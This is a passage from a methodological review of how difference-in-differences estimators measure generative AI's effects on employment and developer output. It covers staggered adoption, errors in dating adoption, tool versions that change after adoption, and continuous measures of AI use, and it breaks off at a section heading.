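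Comparison firms also run out. If the last firms adopt in month 31, estimators of this kind cannot measure any effect after month 30, and they can measure the effect 24 months after adoption only for firms that adopted by month 6. Well before month 30, the firms still without AI may be too unusual to show how adopters would have fared if they had not adopted. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, the firms still without Copilot in mid-2025 had gone two and a half years without buying a tool that most of the others had bought.

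*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) separates recent work on adoption timing from work on violations of parallel trends. The estimators in this section mainly address timing. The minimum-wage application in Callaway and Sant'Anna's 2018 draft shows the limits of correcting for timing alone. They found no harm to teenage employment using a two-way fixed effects regression that allowed each US region its own yearly shocks, but found a decline using their own estimator, adjusted for local characteristics. Their test rejected parallel trends even after the adjustment, so they advised caution about the decline too.

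### Adoption dated by job postings

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) is the most detailed application of these methods to AI and headcount so far. The May 2026 version combines LinkedIn résumés with job postings for 281,111 US firms. To determine when each firm adopted generative AI, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched 198.8 million postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then used a language model to pick out jobs for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build generative AI into the firm's own work. They treat a firm's first such posting as its adoption date. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had adopted by this measure. They made up 3.7% of firms in the data but 16% of employment.

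One study used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to estimate the effect of AI adoption on employment in entry-level and junior positions. The coefficients are flat for eight quarters before adoption. Junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after adoption and is 8% lower after eight quarters. Senior employment shows no comparable decline.

The 8% figure comes from a small and unusual group of firms. The panel ends in the first quarter of 2025, so only firms that first posted an integrator job by the first quarter of 2023 have data eight quarters later. About 30 firms a month did so between September 2021, when the posting data begin, and the end of 2022. The group is therefore roughly 500 firms, plus those that first posted in early 2023, out of more than 10,000 adopters. Many of them were hiring people to work with language models before ChatGPT existed. Adoption rose to around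 400 firms a month from mid-2023, but the panel ends too early to measure how those firms fared after two years.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also ran a simpler comparison, quarter by quarter, between firms that adopt at any point in the sample and firms that never do. Junior employment at the adopters began to fall relative to the other firms in the first quarter of 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. This is hard to reconcile with the event study, which shows no decline before adoption. More than four-fifths of the adopters had not posted an integrator job by March 2023, and few had been adopters for eight quarters when the gap reached 9%. If these firms were already cutting junior jobs, the event study should show it. The two regressions differ in other ways, including whether each firm has its own constant, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

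Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT led firms to expect that AI would soon do some junior work, so firms stopped hiring juniors for it. They say their data cannot test this directly. If it is right, firms reacted before adopting AI, which violates the event study's assumption that they did not. Something else may instead have hit the same kind of firm in 2023. Adopters averaged 546 employees against 108 at other firms, and about half were in information or professional services. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that adopters had been more sensitive to interest-rate surprises from 2015 to 2021, though rates rose much further in 2022 and 2023 than in that period. They also compared junior with senior employment within the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of any shock that hits both equally. Junior employment still fell by about 9% relative to senior employment.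 A shock that hit juniors harder than seniors specifically at adopting firms could still explain the result.

The decline came from reduced hiring. After the start of 2023, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as an 80% reduction, measured against a pre-2023 average of 5.06 junior hires. That average appears to cover all firms in the sample, most of which are small and never adopted. Adopters made about 30 hires per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so hiring 4 fewer juniors is closer to a 25% reduction for them.

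### Adoption dated by earnings calls

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, date adoption by what managers tell investors. They collected 340,361 earnings calls by listed firms in more than 90 countries and used a language model to separate statements that a firm is using or investing in AI from general talk about it. The model's labels agreed with human labels on 87% of 500 sentences. In slides from June 2026, they count a firm as an adopter once it reports using AI in two consecutive quarters. They matched 1,296 adopters with firms in the same sector that never adopted and had similar size, growth and finances before adoption.

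Their outcome is annual employment growth. A paper from March 2026 uses the same calls but counts a firm as adopting at its first mention of using AI, and covers only adopters from 2020 onwards. Both versions report two-way fixed effects beside a newer estimator, in percentage points of growth:

| Version | Two-way fixed effects | Newer estimator |
|---|---|---|
| June slides | −1.43 (standard error 0.38) | Sun and Abraham: −0.95 (standard error 0.29) |
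| March paper | −1.07 (standard error 0.36) | Callaway and Sant'Anna: −1.3 (p = 0.064) |

Replacing the old regression shrinks the estimate by a third in the slides and slightly enlarges it in the paper. Neither change isolates the effect of forbidden comparisons. In the slides, the Sun and Abraham estimate averages only the quarter of adoption and the 12 after it, while the regression uses all later quarters. In the paper, the newer method required complete data, so it used fewer firms. The estimate keeps the same sign in both versions, as expected when half the firms in the sample never adopt.

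Matching made a much bigger difference. In the March paper, the regression on all firms gave −0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, because adopters had been growing faster than other firms before they adopted. A researcher who corrected only for staggered timing could easily have missed this difference in growth. Matching on past growth does not settle the question, because the pre-adoption coefficients in the matched sample pass a joint test in the slides (p = 0.475) but fail it in the paper (p = 0.022). Rice and Guerrini attribute the failure to noise in a single quarter.

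The slides also split the results at ChatGPT's release. The estimate is −0.34 points before the fourth quarter of 2022 and −0.69 from then on, and only the second is statistically significant. Rice and Guerrini interpret this as AI starting to replace labour. However, the two estimates differ by 0.35 points, which is less than the standard error of the first (0.42), so the data do not show that the effect changed. The estimates also draw on different sets of firms, since those that adopted before late 2018 contribute only to the first and those that adopted after ChatGPT's release contribute only to the second.

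### Errors in the adoption date

Both studies infer adoption indirectly instead of measuring AI use. Job postings miss firms that train existing staff, buy ready-made AI from a supplier or leave employees to use chatbots on their own. These firms are placed in the comparison group, and if AI affects them as it affects adopters, they pull the estimate towards zero, as Hosseini and Lichtinger point out. There could be many such firms, since only 3.7% are classed as adopters. A posting can also appear long after a firm starts using AI, or before, if the firm takes a year to fill the job and put the new hire's work into use.

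Dating adoption too late distorts the results of every estimator in this section. Suppose Early adopts in period 2 but is recorded as adopting in period 3, when it posts its first integrator job. With Never as the comparison, adoption appears to reduce Early's headcount by 4, from 99 to 95, when the true reduction is 5. The other lost job appears as a decline before adoption, which a researcher would take as evidence against parallel trends.

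Earnings calls cover only listed companies and record what managers choose to mention or what analysts ask about. By the end of 2025, 86% of the Chinese firms in Rice and Guerrini's slides counted as adopters, against 43% in the United States and 32% in Europe. Differences in what managers tell investors may account for part of that gap. A firm can also count as an adopter because it sells a product that uses AI. In 2015, 80% of the firms that reported AI described customer-facing features or products, which need not change how the firm's own staff work. Even at the end of 2025, only about 20% described purely internal uses.

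Most of these errors make an effect look smaller, but dating adoption by when a company talks about AI can also make it look larger. A company that has already decided to cut staff has a reason to start talking about AI, because investors may prefer to hear about an efficiency programme than about weak sales. Its adoption date would then coincide with job losses that AI did not cause. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that unobserved restructuring plans could confound their results, and matching on past growth cannot control for a plan that has not yet affected headcount.

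## When the AI tool changes after a firm adopts it

An accurate adoption date shows when a firm began using AI, but not which AI tools it has used since. A company that subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022 got autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot added a chat window in September 2023 and, in February 2025, an agent that edits files and runs tests while the programmer watches. In May 2025 GitHub added another agent that works unattended. By then the company had had access to four quite different products, but its adoption date was still 2022.

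### Tool versions

A tool version is a generation of AI product whose effects may differ from the previous generation's. Researchers need a rule for where one version ends and the next begins. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) divides coding tools by who carries out the work. Autocomplete and chat assistants propose text, which the developer must read, adapt and run. An agent opens files, runs commands, reads the errors and tries again, while the developer specifies the task and checks the result. By this rule, agents reached the mass market between November 2024 and May 2025.

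The rule doesn't account for improvement within a generation, which can be large. The leading scores that Quispe and Xu cite on a test of repairing real software rose from 49% in October 2024 to over 70% in May 2025. Two firms that started using agents a year apart may have had very different tools.

Let $V_{it}$ be the version that firm $i$ uses in month $t$, with 0 for no AI, 1 for a chat assistant and 2 for agents. The usual adoption variable $D_{it}$ equals 1 whenever $V_{it}$ is above 0. The average effect among adopters in month $t$ is then

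$$ATT_t = p_{1t}\,\tau_1 + p_{2t}\,\tau_2$$

where $p_{1t}$ and $p_{2t}$ are the shares of adopters using each version, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the average effects of the two versions. Suppose that chat costs a firm 1 job and agents cost it 5. If 20% of adopters use agents, the average loss is 1.8 jobs. If 80% do, it is 4.2 jobs. A study that ran through both dates would find that AI's effect had more than doubled, though neither version's effect had changed.

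Schochet (2021) notes in *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* that the usual framework does not allow units to receive different forms of the treatment, which rules out an AI tool that changes after adoption. Researchers outside AI often violate this assumption too. Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *State policy heterogeneity analyses*, give the example of US databases that track opioid prescriptions. Some states require doctors or pharmacists to check the database before they prescribe or dispense, while others only require them to register. Researchers who code both laws as 1 can find that "the policy" works better in some states than in others, even if each kind of law has the same effect everywhere.

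### Date, cohort and time since adoption

If researchers know only when each firm adopted, they might hope to infer the effect of better tools from the way AI's effect changes over time. The difficulty is that three measures of time are tied together:

$$t = g + e$$

The calendar date $t$ determines which tools are on the market. Time since adoption, $e$, determines how much practice the firm has had, and the cohort $g$ reflects what kind of firm adopts early or late. Any two of these determine the third, so one cannot vary while the other two stay fixed.

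In a second version of the two-firm example, Early adopts a chat assistant in period 2, which reduces its headcount by 1 job. In period 3, both firms start using agents, which are Late's first AI tool. Agents reduce headcount by 5 jobs at any firm that uses them, regardless of the firm's experience with AI.

| Headcount | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 99 | 95 |
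| Late | 100 | 100 | 95 |

The three effects are $E_2 = -1$, $E_3 = -5$ and $L_3 = -5$, an average of −3.67 jobs. The two-way fixed effects estimate is −1. Between periods 1 and 2, Early loses 1 job and Late loses none, a difference of −1. Between periods 2 and 3, Late loses 5 jobs and Early loses 4, so the difference is again −1. The estimate equals the effect of the chat assistant alone, even though two of the three observations with AI come from period 3, when firms use agents.

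It also predicts all six headcounts exactly, with $b = -1$ and a fall of 4 jobs in the constant for period 3. The two comparisons would agree, and a researcher would conclude that AI had eliminated 1 job at each firm in a period when every firm was losing 4 for some other reason.

Adding Never, the firm without AI, lets the estimators built for staggered adoption recover all three effects, but the usual way of presenting them is still misleading. The event-time average is −3 in the period of adoption, when Early's effect is −1 and Late's is −5. One period later it is −5, based on Early alone. On a graph this looks like a firm that cuts 3 jobs at first and then 2 more as it learns to use AI, though no firm in the example learned anything. Averaging by cohort gives −3 for Early and −5 for Late, which makes late adopters look more vulnerable.

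The individual effects do not settle the matter either, because several explanations fit them equally well:

| Explanation | Change from one period's practice | Change from chat to agents | Late's effect relative to Early's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tools | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Learning | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Half of each | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In the "learning" row, agents have the same effect as chat. Early loses 4 more jobs because its managers have worked out how to use AI, and Late loses 5 at once because AI replaces more people at that kind of firm. The headcounts are the same in every row.

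The same holds with any number of firms and periods. Suppose that each group-time effect is the sum of a cohort part, a part for time since adoption and a part for the calendar date:

$$ATT(g,t) = a_g + d_{t-g} + c_t$$

For any number $k$, a researcher can add $k(t-g)$ to the second part, subtract $kt$ from the third and add $kg$ to the first without changing the total, because $k(t-g) - kt + kg = 0$. The researcher can therefore attribute a steady trend to either learning or better tools, as long as the differences between cohorts are adjusted to match. Rubinstein and colleagues reach the same conclusion for state laws. They argue that, under staggered adoption, a researcher cannot divide a law's effect at a given date between how long the law has been in force and what has changed around it without further assumptions.

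One such assumption is that early and late adopters would respond alike to the same tool. In the example, this leaves only the first row of the table. The assumption is hard to accept for AI because the earliest adopters were often unusual firms, as in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data. The decline in junior employment they found could therefore reflect growing skill with AI, better models, or the kind of firm that adopted early enough to appear at the end of the graph.

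Sudden changes in employment are easier to attribute to a cause than steady ones. If employment drops in the same month at firms that adopted the tool one, two and three years earlier, the firms' learning to use it is an unlikely cause, because learning would produce drops at different dates. An update to the tool could explain the drop, but so could something else that happened that month.

### Three generations of coding tools

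The best evidence on how much effects differ between versions comes from software development, because developers leave dated records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with Microsoft's records of who used Copilot. They estimated separate effects for autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises and agents that work unattended.

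The main outcome is commits, the bundles of changes that developers save to a project. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the cumulative increase to about 140%, and adding unattended agents brought it to 180%. An estimate from the autocomplete years would therefore have understated the effect in 2025.

The gains shrink as work approaches a finished product. With all three kinds of tool, developers wrote 17 times as many lines of code, but the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50% and releases, the packaged versions of software that users can install, by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work in between, such as reviewing code and deciding what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between incoming code and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. In their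 model, unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by a factor of at most

$$(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity and $\theta$ measures how strongly that stage's output depends on the incoming code. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the limit is an increase of 26% for as long as human effort stays the same. A forecast of job losses based on commits would therefore be much larger than one based on releases, and the study has no data on employment to show which would be closer.

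The comparison between versions has a similar weakness to the one described above, because different people adopted each version. Developers who adopted autocomplete had averaged about 18 commits a week beforehand, compared with about 6 for those who adopted agents. Demirer and colleagues find larger percentage gains among less active developers, so part of the rise from 40% to 140% may come from differences in who adopted each version. The cumulative figures add up effects from these different groups, and few developers can have contributed to all three effects. The effect of unattended agents is even harder to isolate, because developers who adopted them also used supervised agents about five times as much as before. Demirer and colleagues address this by counting commits written by agents separately from those written by people.

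Developers who don't use AI have become scarce, and someone who seemed not to use it in 2025 might have been using it privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who was active on the same date one year earlier. This also removes seasonal patterns, but not the effects of anything else that happened in 2025 and not in 2024. They checked for such effects by applying the same method to two coding tools that do not use AI, and found very small ones. Their 40% estimate for autocomplete is also roughly consistent with the 26% from the randomized trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, given those trials' wide margin of error. There is no such benchmark for their estimates for agents.

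### One company, two tools

Researchers with complete usage records from a single employer still could not separate one tool from the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, sets of code changes that developers submit for review and the company accepts. Merged pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

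Developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, mostly before the announcement and Claude Code mostly after it. He and colleagues describe the two tools as "nearly collinear with calendar time", meaning that to know the month was almost to know the tool. They gave up on separate effects and counted a developer's first use of either tool as adoption. The four methods they used to estimate its effect gave quite different answers:

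| Method | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| One constant for all months after the announcement | 42% |
| A constant for every month (two-way fixed effects) | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 18%, not statistically significant |
| Imputation | 14%, significant only at the 10% level |

The estimates shrink as the method attributes more of the increase to general changes over time. By early 2026 almost everyone had adopted, so the last two methods had to infer what would have happened without AI from a small group of developers whose output was also rising. Subtracting that rise is right if it was unrelated to AI, but AI probably caused some of it. The company had introduced automated AI reviewers for everyone, and 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded AI use had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as written by AI.

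He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied output per developer by between 1.5 and 2.09, depending on how much of the shared increase came from AI. The true effect could be below 1.5, because that estimate includes a gain that grows with the number of lines a developer has written with AI, and productive developers accumulate those lines faster whether or not AI made them productive.

They also tested whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after each of three new Anthropic models. The estimated changes were +0.16 log points after Sonnet 4.5, −0.01 after Opus 4.5 and −0.25 after Opus 4.6, none of them statistically significant. The same test on a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, gave +0.09. These results are weak evidence that the models made no difference, because only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use after Opus 4.6. The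 records also do not show which model each developer was using. The researchers doubt that this information would have solved the problem, because developers moved to each model over several months while also using AI more.

### Agents and job postings

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to measure how agents in particular affect labour demand. It starts with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. The paper counts a response as agentic if it ends with the model calling an outside tool, for example to run code or search a database.

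| Month | Total tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 15.4% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| March 2026 | 76.9 | 50.6% |
| September 2026 | 483.3 | 76.8% |

On OpenRouter, "using AI" meant something different in September 2026 than it had a year earlier. But token shares exaggerate how often people use agents, because agents use far more text per request. In a sample of requests from June to October 2026, agent and coding tasks made up two-thirds of tokens but only a quarter of requests. OpenRouter's customers may also differ from those who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

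Borri and colleagues do not observe which firms use agents, so they infer exposure from share prices. For each listed firm they run a regression over 26 weeks:

$$r_{i\tau} = \alpha_i + \beta_i F_\tau + \gamma_i r_{m\tau} + \epsilon_{i\tau}$$

Here $r_{i\tau}$ is the return on firm $i$'s shares in week $\tau$ minus the return on a safe asset, $F_\tau$ is that week's growth in agentic tokens and $r_{m\tau}$ is the return on the market. The coefficient $\beta_i$, the firm's "agentic beta", is positive if the shares tend to beat the market in weeks when the use of agents grows quickly.

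They then test whether firms with higher betas go on to advertise fewer jobs. The outcome comes from Lightcast, a company that collects online job advertisements, and covers 34.8 million US postings by 1,784 listed companies. One version of the test is a panel, which updates each beta monthly and relates it to the growth in postings afterwards. The other is an event study around 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a more autonomous version of its coding agent. It fixes each firm's beta three days before the release and compares later postings with the average for July to September. The table gives the percentage difference in posting growth for a firm whose beta is one standard deviation higher, with standard errors in brackets:

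| | Three months | Six months | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | −0.87 (0.58) | −2.11 (0.72) | −3.20 (1.06) |
| Claude Code 2.0 event study | −3.38 (1.91) | −4.73 (1.59) | −4.33 (1.58) |

The event-study estimate amounts to more than 90 fewer advertisements for an average firm with about 2,000 postings over six months. Borri and colleagues also calculated a beta for AI use in general, which correlates at about 0.6 with the agentic beta. When the event study includes both betas, the agentic estimate at six months is −4.15 and the general one is statistically insignificant. The decline appears in advertisements for non-senior jobs (−4.54), not senior ones (−0.39). Advertised wages did not fall.

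#### What the beta measures

A firm's beta reflects the direction of its exposure as well as the amount. If investors expect agents to take a firm's customers, its shares should fall when agent use grows, giving it a negative beta. The regression would treat that firm as less exposed than one that agents do not affect at all. The results therefore compare firms whose shares rise as agent use grows to firms whose shares fall.

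Borri and colleagues checked the measure against companies' regulatory filings. A firm with a beta one standard deviation higher was 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in its filings over the next six months. Overall, 5.5% of observations had such a mention. The relation is statistically clear, but betas explain less than 1% of the variation in mentions. Mentions also don't reliably indicate use, as the studies based on earnings calls showed.

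Twenty-six weeks is a short period for estimating a beta from something as erratic as weekly token growth. Random error would normally shrink the estimated effect on postings, so it cannot easily explain the result. A coincidence in those weeks could explain it, because every firm's beta depends on the same 26 growth rates. The window, which preceded the Claude Code release, started around the end of March 2025. It included the US tariff announcements of early April and the stock market's fall and recovery, while agentic tokens rose from 0.2 trillion in March to 1.5 trillion in May. A company could have a high agentic beta because its shares recovered strongly as tariff fears eased, and tariffs could also be why it later advertised fewer jobs. Controlling for the market's return and the firm's industry removes only part of this bias.

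Varying the window from 20 to 34 weeks in the panel gave six-month estimates from −1.5 to −2.3. This is reassuring about the choice of 26 weeks, but the windows overlap heavily and include most of the same events.

#### Where postings fell

If coding agents caused the decline, it should be largest at technology companies and in office work. In the event study, the estimate for technology and telecommunications firms is small and statistically insignificant, while the estimate for health companies is −6.71. The estimate is −2.27 for management, business, science and arts occupations and −2.80 for production and transport. Borri and colleagues also split jobs by three existing scores of AI exposure and found no significant difference between high-scoring and low-scoring jobs on any of them.

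They interpret this as a broad effect that the older scores don't capture. The beta could also reflect something other than AI's ability to do the work. Coding agents could reduce hiring in a hospital group's offices within six months, but they are a less obvious reason for a company to advertise for fewer drivers.

#### Postings, dates and overlapping evidence

Because the study measures postings, it does not show whether these firms hired fewer people. A firm can fill several jobs from one advertisement or move existing staff into vacancies. The study also compares firms with one another, so it does not show how much agents changed the total number of postings.

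None of the monthly estimates from January 2024 up to the release is statistically distinguishable from zero. This supports parallel trends, but not very strongly, because the monthly estimates are noisy. The October 2025 estimate, for example, has a standard error of about 2.1 points. With that much noise, a gap of 3% or 4% in any one month before the release would also have been indistinguishable from zero, and the main result is a gap of under 5%.

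Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on the same day as Sonnet 4.5, the model behind it, which does not matter much if the aim is to measure their combined effect. A US federal government shutdown began two days later and could have affected hiring at firms that depend on public money. Anthropic then released Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February. The nine-month estimate therefore covers everything that affected high-beta and low-beta firms differently after September 2025, including several later tools.

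The panel provides little independent check on the event study because both largely measure the same episode. Agentic tokens first appear in January 2025 and the postings data end in July 2026. Estimating a beta takes up some of that period and following postings takes another nine months, which leaves only about four starting months, from July to October 2025. These surround the Claude Code release. The study is good evidence that firms with high agentic betas advertised fewer jobs from late 2025, but only suggestive evidence that agents were the reason.

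### Separating one version from the next

The most direct remedy is to give each version its own adoption date. Researchers could compare firms that add agents to their chat assistants with firms that still have only chat:

effect of adding agents = change at firms that add agents − change at firms that keep only chat

In the two-firm example, suppose a third firm adopted chat at the same time as Early but never moved to agents, so its headcount stayed at 99 in period 3. Early lost 4 jobs in that period and the third firm lost none, so comparing them gives the correct effect of −4. The comparison assumes that chat's effect would have developed the same way at both firms, so they should have adopted chat at about the same time. It measures the effect of agents on a firm that already uses chat, which may differ from the effect on a firm that goes straight to agents, as Late did.

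Quispe and Xu use a design of this kind for individual developers. They compared developers who adopted Claude Code between April and September 2025 with those who adopted it later. They dated adoption by a developer's first commit written with the tool and excluded anyone who had visibly used a competing agent before. Chat assistants had been available for more than two years by then, so the results cannot reflect first access to AI. In the month of adoption, developers worked in 2.5 more programming languages than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of 0.9 before adoption. About two-thirds of the increase remained when Quispe and Xu excluded everything written with Claude.

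But the decision to upgrade may not be random, even when users upgrade on different dates. For example, someone may install Claude Code because they want to build an application in an unfamiliar language. Quispe and Xu therefore describe their results as associations. The approach also fails when a software supplier upgrades every customer on the same day, because no customers remain on the old version for comparison.

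When upgrades reach all firms at once, averaging by calendar time is more informative than averaging by event time. In the example, the calendar-time averages are −1 for period 2 and −5 for period 3, which match the true effects of chat and agents because the firms don't learn with experience. In real data, a calendar-time average mixes firms with different amounts of experience. Schochet illustrates this with a school improvement programme in Tennessee that began in periods 6, 7 and 8 of the data. By period 8, the three groups of schools had been in the programme for three, two and one periods. Schochet prefers event-time averages because their meaning is clearer, but that advantage disappears when the treatment changes from month to month.

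Studies would do better to report the group-time effects before averaging them, so that readers can compare early and late adopters at the same date, when they had access to the same tools but had different amounts of practice. Readers could also look for a break in the effects at the same date in every cohort. The experience of He and colleagues suggests that such breaks may be hard to find, because people take months to move to a new model.

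Borri and colleagues fix exposure before a release, so they don't need adoption dates. Firms cannot change their measured exposure in response to the new tool, and because the release date is the same for every firm, there are no forbidden comparisons. But the measure must use only data from before the release. Borri and colleagues point out that one of the exposure scores they tested, which Anthropic built from use of Claude, includes data from November 2025, so it could reflect how people responded to Claude Code 2.0.

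With a single release date, time since the release can't be separated from calendar time, so the estimate includes the effects of every later event that affects exposed firms differently from others. Testing a made-up release date, as He and colleagues did, can show whether exposed firms were already diverging. Repeating the analysis for several real releases would help more, because an unrelated event is unlikely to coincide with every one. But Anthropic's releases in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026 were only two or three months apart. If firms take longer than that to change their hiring, they will still be responding to one release when the next arrives.

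## Measuring effects when AI use varies by degree

A study that records only whether a firm has adopted AI puts a firm with a few chatbot subscriptions in the same category as one whose agents run all day. Many researchers therefore measure how much AI each firm uses, or how exposed each occupation is to it. These measures also allow comparisons once nearly every firm uses some AI. But comparing heavy users with light users requires a stronger assumption than comparing users with non-users. It also requires a reliable measure of how much AI is used, which researchers often lack.

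### Any AI and more AI

Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant’Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, distinguish two effects. The first is the effect of using amount $d$ instead of none, among the firms that chose $d$:

$$ATT(d|d) = E[Y(d) - Y(0) \mid D = d]$$

The second is the effect of using a little more AI. If AI use comes in whole units, this is the effect of the last unit on the same firms, $E[Y(d) - Y(d-1) \mid D = d]$. If the amount varies continuously, it is the slope of the outcome with respect to the amount.

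The effect of adopting AI can differ greatly from the effect of using more of it. Suppose a firm stops hiring juniors as soon as it adopts AI, and using more AI afterwards changes nothing. A researcher who mistook the large effect of adoption for the effect of greater use would wrongly forecast further job losses as use grows.

Ordinary parallel trends is enough to estimate the first effect, by comparing firms that chose $d$ with firms that use no AI. Callaway and colleagues show that subtracting the light users' estimate from the heavy users' generally does not give the effect of using more.

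### Why ordinary parallel trends is not enough

Suppose type A firms lose one job for every unit of AI they use, and type B firms lose three because AI can do more of the work at type B firms. For the same reason, type B firms buy two units and type A firms buy one. Without AI, headcount would have stayed flat at every firm, so the ordinary parallel trends assumption holds exactly.

| Change in headcount | No AI | One unit | Two units | Amount chosen |
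|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | −1 | −2 | One unit |
| Type B | 0 | −3 | −6 | Two units |

Researchers observe that A firms lose 1 job and B firms lose 6. The difference suggests that the extra unit of AI costs 5 jobs, though no firm loses more than 3 from any one unit. The comparison adds together two things:

$$-5 = \underbrace{-3}_{\text{effect of B's second unit}} + \underbrace{(-3) - (-1)}_{\text{B's first unit compared with A's}}$$

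Callaway and colleagues call the second part selection bias. To measure the effect of B firms' second unit, a researcher needs to know what would have happened to B firms with one unit, but the data show one-unit outcomes only for A firms.

Selection bias can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect. If the firms that lose 3 jobs per unit of AI bought one unit and the firms that lose 1 job per unit bought two, the first group would lose 3 jobs each and the second group 2. The extra unit would then seem to create a job. This could happen if the heaviest users of AI are firms where it mostly helps existing staff.

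The assumption that rules out selection bias is strong parallel trends:

$$E[Y_2(d) - Y_1(0) \mid D > 0] = E[Y_2(d) - Y_1(0) \mid D = d]$$

Periods 1 and 2 are before and after adoption. The left side is the average change in headcount if every adopter had used amount $d$, and the right side is the change at the firms that chose $d$. In the example, with equal numbers of A and B firms, firms would have lost an average of 2 jobs each if they had all used one unit. The firms that chose one unit lost only 1, so the assumption fails.

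Flat trends before adoption do not support this strong assumption, because no firm has any AI yet and nobody can see how firms respond to different amounts of it. Callaway and colleagues observe that economists commonly state the ordinary assumption but interpret their results as if they had made the strong one.

Researchers can sometimes rely on weaker assumptions. If they assume that any given amount of AI would eliminate at least as many jobs at heavy users as at light users, then the extra unit eliminates at most 5 jobs at heavy users. They can also compare only firms that use similar amounts of AI or have similar characteristics. Or they can ignore the amount and compare all users with non-users, which gives an average loss of 3.5 jobs in the example and requires only ordinary parallel trends. This last comparison is no longer possible once every firm uses some AI.

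### What a single coefficient measures

Most studies of amounts use the two-way fixed effects regression, with the amount in place of the adoption switch:

$$Y_{it} = \eta_i + \theta_t + \beta D_i \times Post_t + v_{it}$$

With two periods, $\beta$ is the slope of a line fitted to the changes in headcount plotted against the amount of AI. In the example, $\beta$ is −5 when the data contain equal numbers of A and B firms and no others. Adding one non-user with flat headcount for each pair of A and B firms changes it to −3, and adding a very large number of non-users brings it to −2.6. AI's effect on any given firm is the same in all three cases.

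Even under strong parallel trends, the regression gives the most weight to responses near the average amount of use, whether or not many users are close to that average. Callaway and colleagues illustrate this with a 1983 reform of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. The reform ended a subsidy for hospitals' labour costs but kept one for capital such as equipment, and it most affected hospitals with many Medicare patients. It raised depreciation's share of operating costs, a measure of capital use, by an average of 0.80 percentage points, or about 18%.

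The regression coefficient was 1.14, which implies that a hospital with 10 percentage points more Medicare patients would respond by an extra 0.11 points. When Callaway and colleagues averaged the slope over the affected hospitals, they got −0.08, with a standard error of 0.19. The reform clearly changed what hospitals did, but slightly more exposure to it had no detectable effect on average.

### When use keeps rising

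These results extend to staggered adoption, but only if each firm keeps using the same amount of AI it started with. The adoption date and the amount then describe the firm's whole history with AI, and researchers can draw separate event-study graphs for light and heavy users. *Event-Studies with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna) does this for fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, in US counties. Where the geology suited fracking best, employment was about 2% higher one year after drilling began and 7% higher after four. Other counties with some potential showed no detectable effect until the third year, when employment was about 2% higher.

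Unlike a county's geology, a firm's use of AI changes over time. Suppose a firm uses one unit of AI in its first year and two in its second, while its headcount falls from 100 to 97 and then to 94. Each unit may have removed 3 jobs immediately, or the first may have removed 3 jobs a year for two years and the second none. A researcher who classifies the firm by its initial use will see a growing effect in both cases and may attribute the growth to delay, even though in the first case it came from the second unit.

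Classifying firms by their latest amount of AI use is no safer, because changes in headcount can affect that amount. A growing firm buys more subscriptions, and a firm that cuts staff raises its AI spending per employee without spending more on AI.

*Difference-in-Differences with Time-varying Continuous Treatments using Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2024) instead defines the treatment as the whole sequence of amounts over time. It assumes parallel trends under positive amounts of treatment rather than under no treatment, so it again restricts how differently firms can respond to AI. The number of possible sequences also grows quickly: three levels of use over four quarters give 81, and few firms will share any one of them.

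*Difference-in-Differences Estimators for Treatments Continuously Distributed at Every Period* (2022) offers another approach that allows the amount of use to change every period, but its main estimators may fail if past use still affects today's outcome. A variant accounts for the effects of use one period earlier. Accounting for each further period of delay shrinks the usable sample, which is a problem for AI because its effects on employment may take years to appear. If firms already use different amounts of AI when the data begin, earlier unrecorded changes in use may also still be affecting headcount.

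### Exposure as an amount

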